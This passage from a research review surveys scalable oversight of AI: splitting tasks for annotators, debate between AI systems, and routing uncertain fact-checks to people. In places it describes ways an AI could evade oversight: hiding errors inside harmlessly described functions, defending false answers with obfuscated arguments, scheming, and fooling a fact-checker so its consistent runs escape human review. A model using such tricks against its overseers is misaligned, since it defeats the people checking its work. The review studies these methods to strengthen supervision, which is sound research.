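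The same splits helped AI judges. On one set of problems, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether its own programs worked rose from 10.2% to 42.9%. But only about 18% of GPT-4's programs on that set worked, so if the judged programs were typical, calling every program wrong would have been right around 80% of the time.

### From repairing a program to judging one

The experiment was easier than an annotator's usual work in several ways. The non-experts were competent programmers who could repair 30% of the programs without help, and Wen and colleagues leave novices and people who can't program to future work. None of the problems came from a set designed to mislead. If a model had learned to hide an error, the error might remain hidden after the program was split into parts, or the model might put it inside a function with a harmless-sounding description.

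The tests matter even more, because people could submit a program during the repair and see how many tests it passed, so they knew whether a change had helped and when they had finished. Every program in the test set was also broken, so nobody had to decide whether there was a fault. The annotator with the two database programs does have to decide that, and has no test score to help.

This may explain why critiques made no significant difference in the CriticGPT experiment on competition programs, where annotators couldn't run the code. No experiment has yet compared critiques and decomposition on the same programs under the same conditions, so the difference in results isn't good evidence that decomposition helps more.

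A related approach is to split a question into parts and give some to people and others to an AI system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this did better than both unassisted people and AI alone on one dataset.

### Errors between the parts

Suppose an assistant splits the faulty database program into two functions. One lists "possible duplicates", which are pairs of clients with the same name and birthday. The other takes a list of pairs and deletes the second client in each. Both functions do what their descriptions say, so an annotator who checks them one at a time will approve both. The fault is in how the program combines them, because it deletes clients who may not be duplicates.

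An annotator who reads the two descriptions side by side before checking any code has a good chance of noticing this, much as people noticed the problem with the doors. Noticing such faults gets harder as the number of parts grows, because ten parts form 45 pairs and some faults involve three or more parts. If different people check different parts, perhaps nobody reads both descriptions.

Some tasks may not have useful parts. Yin and colleagues present their method as an option for tasks that don't split easily. In their method, specialists only rule out answers from their own field.

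### Parts that still need judgement

One question in the transit tree is how the city should weigh costs now against costs later, which research cannot settle. Christiano and colleagues accept that people will have to make value judgements like this one, and hope $X$ learns to make them as people do.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that such questions are a serious problem for plans to have AI systems do safety research. They consider a developer who wants to know how likely it is that its next AI system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The developer can't safely find out by releasing the system and watching, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on weaker models. Part of the assessment might be deciding how relevant a particular experiment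 is to the new system. Experts could disagree about that, and if they get it wrong, the whole assessment may be wrong too.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, the 2018 proposals assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. In safety research, some parts will remain hard to judge however finely the developer splits the question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a similar limit on supervising a model's work step by step. The evidence for step-by-step supervision comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and is strongest where each step has a checkable answer. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no such steps.

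Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They call it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

Even that condition may not be enough. Suppose an annotator is right about a question as a whole 60% of the time. An assistant splits it into five parts, and the annotator is right about each of them 90% of the time. If the conclusion needs all five and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting everything right is

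$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

In this case, the annotator gains nothing from the split, even though the parts are much easier than the whole. The case is pessimistic, because some mistakes won't affect the conclusion and others will produce contradictions that the annotator can notice. But it means a developer has to test whether people reach better conclusions with the split, not just whether they find the parts easier.

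### Uncertainty that the parts share

The calculation above holds only if the mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. In the transit example, copies of the same AI system answer all the subquestions. If that system overestimates how fast the city will grow, its forecasts of passenger numbers, ticket sales and crowding will all favour the larger design. The annotator may take this agreement as confirmation, although the forecasts all rest on the same mistake.

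Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%, because every paper is wrong if the theory is false. An annotator could correctly estimate each paper's chance of error and still be far too confident that the system isn't scheming.

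Papers can be connected by more than a shared theory. The AI systems that write them may have the same training, their reviewers may have the same biases, and their experiments may use the same methods. Some of these connections are hard to find, and a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods don't handle these connections satisfactorily, because most of them treat combining the parts as the easy step.

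One suggestion is to borrow from other fields that combine connected judgements, such as forecasting and safety engineering, where people draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These networks can only include dependencies that someone has thought of. A developer could also have an AI agent pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to get wrong, but the annotator would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

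## Letting two AI systems argue opposite sides

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, each trying to win, and a person who knows less than they do, called the judge, decides which one wins. An annotator working alone who suspects an error somewhere in a long argument has to choose which part to examine. In a debate, the opposing system chooses which part to challenge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents debate as an extension of critiques. A critique may itself need checking, and in a debate each side has a reason to criticise what the other says. If a critic falsely claims that a database program deletes the wrong records, the program's defender can point to the line that prevents this.

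### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In the basic game, both debaters see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks whoever said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes in a range. The question is how many primes there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven.

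Alice has to split her total in two, so she claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits that count into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second count. She then claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15, and Bob disputes the last count. Alice now has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and she picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by three, so Bob wins.

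Alice could have put the extra prime in a different part of the range, but Bob would then have disputed the count for that part. If she had given the correct total, six, all her counts could have been true, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth. The debate also stays short because each split halves the range, so 20 splits are enough for the primes below a million.

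Complexity theory describes how far this can go in principle. Let $H$ be a judge who can quickly check a short exchange about a question $q$. In a debate with two turns, Alice wins if

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

This means she can make a statement $x$ that the judge accepts whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. With more turns, a debate can settle harder questions. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. By comparison, a judge who only checks answers can settle problems in NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

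They also ran a small experiment with software in all three roles. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance and could change its answer.

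The lying debater could reveal misleading pixels but couldn't fake any. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin.

### When a lie is hard to expose

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Leike and colleagues asked whether this holds for statements that nobody can easily check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better at persuasion and deception than they are.

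Irving and colleagues had similar worries. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind. The decisive step may also involve concepts the judge doesn't know. In their example, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long narrows to one inference about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". A judge who doesn't know the terms can still see whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about relying on this.

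Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence rather than a single step, so Bob can show that one piece is weak without showing that the answer is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only the overconfident ones. The judge must still understand how probabilities combine.

A more specific objection is that a debater can defend a false answer with an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the error. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob may be sure that her conclusion is false, but if he has to dispute one step, he will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. If he could instead win by saying only that there must be a mistake somewhere, he could also defeat a long argument that is entirely correct.

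In the prime-number game, Bob can always find the false count, but only because he knows how many primes are in every range. No practical system could work that out for a large enough range. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They note that the original theory assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

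The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the estimator doesn't have to name the one false step. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes this protocol as a way to mitigate obfuscated arguments. The results for prover-estimator debate are theoretical and don't show that a person can follow the debates.

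### Debates about stories

The early experiments with human judges used the QuALITY questions about long stories. Two of them, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), had people who knew the story write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. In the second study, they also wrote counter-arguments. The judges, who could look at the story only briefly, were about as accurate with the arguments as without them. In the single-turn study, judges did do better when they saw extracts that a person had selected from the story.

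*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used human debaters, but its judges couldn't read the story. They saw only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. They could question the debaters and decided when to stop. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer that was right half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

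Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges again couldn't see the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without the story or a debate. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as one would hope if truth gives a debater an advantage.

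| | Debaters | Access to the story | Length | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | A short look | One or two turns | No better than without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | Until the judge stopped | 84%, against 74% for consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Verified quotations only | Several turns | 88%, against 60% without help |

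Michael and colleagues had three explanations for why their result differed from the earlier ones, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Their debates were longer, their judges couldn't read any of the story, and their judges could ask questions. The experiments differed in all three ways at once, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

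Hiding the story from the judge probably matters a great deal. A judge who can't read it has much more to gain from anyone who can. Verified quotations also help the judge, because a debater can choose them misleadingly but can't invent them, as with pixels in the digit experiment. An annotator often has neither advantage. With the two database programs, for example, the annotator can already read all of the code.

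Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly. Carro and colleagues, summarising the paper, note that debate could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

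### Judges with strong opinions

People usually have some opinion about a question before they hear a debate, but the stories gave judges little to be biased about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people and picked 68, half of whom held mainstream views and half of whom thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

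Participants first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. They then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and could ask questions in each round. The debaters and the consultant could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Participants couldn't open either kind, so they decided from the arguments alone. Each condition had 448 sessions, averaging about 11 minutes each.

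| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and under five points for sceptical judges, which could be chance. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, which suggests that much of debate's advantage came from helping judges who were already right keep their answers.

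Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. It improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. Judges were still overconfident in both conditions.

These numbers are weaker evidence for debate than they appear, because every participant did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of the 68 back for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people didn't start with much better answers, as the "before" column shows. But they had practised questioning an AI system on this kind of claim and were probably more careful than average, which may explain some of debate's ten-point lead.

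### The adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy is also a disputed baseline, because an ordinary assistant argues for its own answer and is usually right more than half the time.

Rahman and colleagues report consultancies separately by whether the consultant had the right answer, so we can estimate how much this matters. Judges were right in about 84% of the 218 sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer, and in about 37% of the other 230. If a consultant were right a share $p$ of the time and judges responded in the same way, their accuracy would be

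$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1 - p)$$

This exceeds debate's 70% once $p$ is above roughly 0.7. On these claims, a single adviser that was right 75% of the time would have helped people more than the debates did.

The estimate is rough. An honest adviser would mostly make mistakes on hard claims, where judges are less likely to notice them, while people who knew the adviser was usually right might trust it more. The study also doesn't report how accurate GPT-4o was on these claims by itself.

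The baseline is defensible if a developer can't rule out that a model is deceiving its annotators. It then matters how well they resist an advocate for the wrong answer, and an adviser that is nearly always right rarely tests this. The 37% is useful for that purpose. But a developer deciding whether to replace an ordinary assistant with a debate needs a different comparison. Recchia and colleagues made one, and their participants did no better than the model's own answer even after reading arguments for both sides.

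Debates in these experiments are artificial in the same way. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their answers and may both choose the same one. Irving and colleagues counted this as a safety advantage, because no debater gets a reward for defending an answer it knows to be false. In most experiments, one debater has to defend such an answer. Kenton and colleagues also let the systems choose, and judges were then convinced of a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

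### Judges who start out wrong

The human study by Carro and colleagues (2026) avoids some of these problems. Each of its 507 participants was assigned to only one condition, so nobody got practice in consultancy before judging a debate. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. For each question, participants chose between a true statement and a plausible false one.

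In the debate condition, participants read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and participants could ask it questions. They weren't allowed to look anything up.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debate, a statistically significant increase. The change in consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. It also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy might have risen a little even if people had guessed again.

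The number of people who changed their minds gives a fairer comparison:

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultants corrected wrong answers about as often as debates did, but they talked people out of right answers just as readily. As in the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. It therefore seems to reduce over-reliance on persuasive wrong arguments without making people ignore right ones. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate, but didn't make them more accurate.

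Even after the debate, only 53 of the 92 judges were right, which isn't clearly better than guessing. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Among people who began with a false general belief about the topic, the share who were right rose from 20% to 44%, a large improvement that still left most of them mistaken.

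One of the debates, over what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, may show why. One debater said that the country banned such flights and cited the Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other said that the country had concluded after some research that the technology wasn't viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has heard of the Concorde can settle this at once, but any other judge has two confident accounts and no way to check either.

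Carro and colleagues also tested whether people applied what they had learned to another question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but it could also be chance. They wrote the statements themselves from published sources and didn't have specialists verify them.

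### Panels of judges

A majority vote should help if judges make different mistakes, but only once the debate has persuaded most of them of the right answer. When three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

Carro and colleagues formed groups of three people who had read the same debate, 72 groups in all, and combined their answers without having them meet. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy in the human experiments. Confidence gave some indication of accuracy, since 75% of post-debate answers given with at least 85% confidence were right, but these made up little more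 than a quarter of all answers.

Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy further. In another condition, 127 participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence rose by another five points after the discussion.

The mixed panels each had one person and two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The 105 people on them were right 50.5% of the time at first, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion. None of these changes was statistically significant. People's confidence rose from 63% to 76%.

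This is weak evidence about whether an AI colleague would help a judge, because the experimenters set up the two AI systems to hold opposite beliefs and argue for opposite statements. A person who had just read a debate therefore got more arguments for the same two statements. The discussion made the AI systems less accurate. Those that started with the correct belief were right 98.8% of the time after the debate but only 88.4% after the discussion. The study didn't test a panel whose AI members gave their honest opinions.

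### Models in place of human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most debate experiments use language models for at least some of the judging. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Experiments with model judges can compare many versions of a protocol and directly test whether a particular model could serve as a judge, but they are much weaker evidence about how people judge.

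One reason is that the models can often answer correctly before the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before the debates and 79% after, though this drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma 3, a much smaller model with four billion parameters, fell from 72% to 48%.

To get models that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a false belief but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under these instructions fell from 13% to 8%, whereas the accuracy of people with false beliefs rose from 20% to 44%. The model may have been following the instruction to hold the false belief, so it is hard to say whether the debate failed to persuade it.

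When a small model is the judge, the results can also reflect its biases more than the effects of debate. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, so an experiment that used only one order would have made debate look either harmless or very harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order.

A model that is about as accurate as people may still make different mistakes. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of the debates and people after 70.1%, but they disagreed on 32% of the verdicts. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 42%. Giving the models the human participants' age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs raised their accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but they didn't agree with people any more often about debates.

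A model judge can therefore estimate average accuracy fairly well on some tasks without showing which arguments would mislead a person. This matters most if a developer trains debaters to persuade a model judge, because the debaters may learn arguments that persuade that model but not people, or the reverse.

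## Sending uncertain items to people and choosing what to show them

In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o and the human judges were about equally accurate but disagreed on almost a third of the verdicts, so each was right on some items where the other was wrong. Routing is meant to exploit such differences by using the AI's judgement on some items and people's on the rest. Choosing which items to send to people is hard because nobody knows which ones the AI got wrong.

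Jain and colleagues used the AI's own confidence to decide which items to send to people. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one is about phosphorus and nitrogen acting as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote served as the reference answer.

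### Routing by confidence

The procedure has four steps:

1. An AI fact-checker, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence.
2. It does all this 50 times. A program throws out the runs with formatting errors, which leaves about 33 on average.
3. The majority verdict of these runs is the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agree with it is the AI's confidence.
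4. If the confidence is above a threshold, the AI's answer stands. Otherwise several people check the sentence, and their majority vote replaces it.

A sentence is sent to people when the AI's confidence, measured as the share of runs that agree, is below 0.62. For example, if 30 of 33 runs agree, the confidence is 0.91 and the AI's answer is kept, but if only 20 agree, the confidence is 0.61 and the sentence is sent to people.

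For the human votes, Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking. They worked without AI help, and each sentence got between five and six votes on average. The middle column below follows from the other two:

| | All 1,918 sentences | AI confident (1,638) | AI unsure (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | about 92% | 60.5% |
| People, pooled vote | 80.6% | about 82% | 71.3% |

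If a share $s$ of the items goes to people, who are right on a share $h$ of them where the AI would have been right on a share $a$, overall accuracy rises by

$$s\,(h-a) = \tfrac{280}{1918}\,(71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

This raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct labels. It works because the AI's accuracy is about 32 points lower on the sentences it is unsure about than on those it is confident about, while people's accuracy is only 11 points lower. If people struggled with the same sentences as the AI, or if the AI's confidence were only weakly related to its accuracy, routing would not improve the results.

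The gain is limited because few sentences go to people. Even if they judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would only reach 93.5%. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, 125 are high-confidence, so no person checks them. High confidence only means that the runs agree, and runs of the same model can all make the same mistake. This is a particular worry if the supervised model has learned to fool the fact-checker, because a trick that works every time would make all the runs agree, and the sentence would not be sent to a person. A developer could guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the high-confidence sentences.

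Routing also takes a lot of annotator time. These annotators made about 25 judgements an hour, so collecting the votes on 280 sentences would take around 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct label.

Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these sentences, then measured the gain on the same sentences. They acknowledge having no separate set for choosing the threshold, so the gain on new sentences may well be smaller. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which is somewhat reassuring. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a more careful way to set such rules. It uses experts' evaluations of an AI system's answers to decide which answers to release without review, while controlling the error rate among those released. The gain may also depend on the task, since routing added only 0.4 points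 over AI alone in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

### What to put on the screen

The AI's research might help people who check the 280 uncertain sentences, even though they judge these sentences better than the AI does. It might also lead them to abandon right answers. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results to share, Bridgers (2024) noted that some ways of presenting the AI's work could be more helpful but also more leading.

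The fact-checker's full report has five parts. Take the claim that strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs:

- The search results list the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- The evidence is a selection of word-for-word quotations, for example that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
- The reasoning explains how the evidence bears on each claim.
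- The verdict is "accurate".
- The confidence is "high (95%)".

Jain and colleagues split their annotators into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and gave each group a different display. One group saw no AI output, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results and the evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence. The last group saw two reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every group that saw AI output also read warnings that the output could be misleading.

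The table gives the average accuracy of individual annotators, not pooled votes, on the 280 unsure sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other two numbers in its row.

| Display | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
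| Two opposed reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people the evidence helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse than chance despite the warnings. Adding the AI's confidence as well didn't solve this. Over-reliance was also statistically significant when people saw the verdict and confidence without the evidence, but not when they saw the verdict alone.

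Showing people two opposed reports avoided over-reliance, but perhaps only because people ignored the reports. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the fact-checker had not been trained to argue for both sides.

Evidence may have done better because the AI can find the right quotations but draw the wrong conclusion from them. An annotator who sees only the quotations can still draw the right one. For the two database programs, the equivalent would be showing the annotator what each program does with two clients who share a name and birthday, without saying which program is better. This might work too, but the study only covered facts that people could look up.

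The case for showing evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The six-point improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.023$), but nine displays were compared with the same baseline, so one such result could be due to chance. The evidence display also did significantly better than only two other displays, the opposed reports and the verdict with confidence. There is much stronger statistical support for the finding that showing reasoning and verdicts together misleads people when the AI is wrong ($p < 0.001$).

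Annotators took longer per sentence with each of the displays than without AI output, and they took longest when shown only the search results. A developer who wants cheaper labels would therefore have little reason to add this kind of assistance.

### Why routing changes which display is best

Reasoning and verdicts might still be the better choice on other sentences. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the items, and people respond to each display as they did on these 280, the two displays give

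$$\text{evidence: } 0.79a + 0.64(1-a) \qquad \text{reasoning and verdict: } 0.86a + 0.45(1-a)$$

The evidence display is better when $a$ is below about 0.73. The AI was right on 60.5% of the unsure sentences and 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. On the full set, the display with reasoning and verdict would therefore be better. A developer who chose a display by testing on the full set could pick the wrong one for the sentences that people receive.

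Jain and colleagues consider this interaction one of their main findings. They later tried varying the display with the level of confidence, but this didn't improve overall accuracy. The sentences where the more leading displays work well are the ones where the AI does better without people.

### Other experiments on explanations and evidence

An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found a similar pattern. When the AI's explanation was right, people who saw it were 87% accurate, compared with 79% for people who saw retrieved passages and 73% for people who saw explanations for both sides. When the AI's explanation was wrong, people who saw both sides (56%) were more accurate than people who saw only the wrong explanation, but about as accurate as people who saw the passages (54%).

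People can also fail to benefit from accurate verdicts. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people did. The participants were ordinary readers, who may have had less reason to be careful than annotators do.

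Showing the work step by step also doesn't seem to be enough. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) gave 233 people a workflow that set out the intermediate steps of a fact-check with supporting documents. The study found that people didn't always follow the AI blindly. Across all conditions, they were right 66% of the time, while the AI alone was right 70% of the time, so always following it would have made them more accurate here.

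### Annotators who improve with practice

Jain and colleagues needed more votes per sentence to see what routing could achieve with evidence. They invited the whole pool, including people from the earlier rounds, and gave everyone the evidence display. The pooled votes were right on 84.5% of the unsure sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted votes from the first round. Routing the unsure sentences to these voters raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

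That is the highest figure in the study, but it compares assisted votes with unassisted votes from an earlier round, and the annotators had been getting better in the meantime. A final round collected new votes with and without assistance at the same time:

| Round | Display | Individual accuracy, unsure sentences | Overall accuracy with routing, pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No AI output | Not given | 89.3% |
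| Second | No AI output | 67.3% | Too few votes |
| Second | Evidence | 73.3% | Too few votes |
| Third | Evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Final | No AI output | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Final | Evidence | No clear difference | 90.5% |
| Final | Full report with confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

By the final round, unassisted individuals were nearly as accurate on the unsure sentences as people had been with evidence in the third round. With routing, accuracy was only 0.2 points higher with the evidence display than with no assistance, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918. Much of the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3% may therefore have come from practice. The final round had fewer votes per sentence, so its figures aren't fully comparable with the 91.3%.

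The evidence did help in the second round, when both groups worked over the same period, so it may be useful mainly to people who are new to a task. The full report with confidence made practised annotators clearly less accurate (70.0%, compared with 74.1% without help). If a developer tests an assistant once and then leaves it in place, it could start to lower accuracy as its users improve.

On the full set, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the final round. Practice may explain the improvement, since the annotators had worked on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, but the more careful annotators may also have been more likely to come back. The pooled votes reached 85.8% accuracy in the final round, but how much they improved is unclear because the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first.

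Paying annotators for accuracy did not replace practice. In a related test, some annotators could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. When they worked without AI output, they did better than annotators who weren't offered the bonus on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% versus 61.4%), but not significantly better overall. The bonus also didn't stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts, although earlier research had found that higher stakes reduce over-reliance.

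### Showing people a probability

In an independent fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for the best way to divide the work when people see only the AI's estimate of the probability that a claim is true. Suppose that estimate is $x$ and is well calibrated, so that claims with an estimate of 0.9 are true 90% of the time. Simply following the AI is then right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the share of claims that people get right when they see the estimate. The developer should let the AI decide whenever

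$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x)$$

For example, if people who see an estimate of 0.95 are right 88% of the time, they are seven percentage points less accurate than if they had followed it. If people who see an estimate of 0.55 are right 70% of the time, they are fifteen points more accurate than the AI. This comparison gives a reason for each threshold, whereas Jain and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept one that worked well.

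Agarwal and colleagues estimated $V$ in a first stage, used it to predict how well five policies would do, and then tested the policies on new participants. Their preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), called for 2,000 people to assess eight claims under each policy. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

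The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people along with its estimate. But leaving out the estimate made no detectable difference, because an estimate from an unsure AI contains little information. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that verdicts and confidence scores didn't help on sentences the AI was unsure about. It doesn't contradict their finding about evidence, because participants in this study never saw any.

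People in this experiment followed confident estimates too little, mostly because they overestimated how good their own information was, so over-reliance was not the main problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake among professional radiologists. AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the case.

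Annotators can therefore follow an AI too much when it is unsure and too little when it is confident. Routing partly addresses both problems, because people can't overrule the AI on items where it is confident and needn't see its verdict on the others.

Routing may become less useful as AI systems improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, but Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026. With the newer model, the best policy would send a much smaller but still substantial share of claims to people, and it would be barely more accurate than leaving every claim to the AI. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

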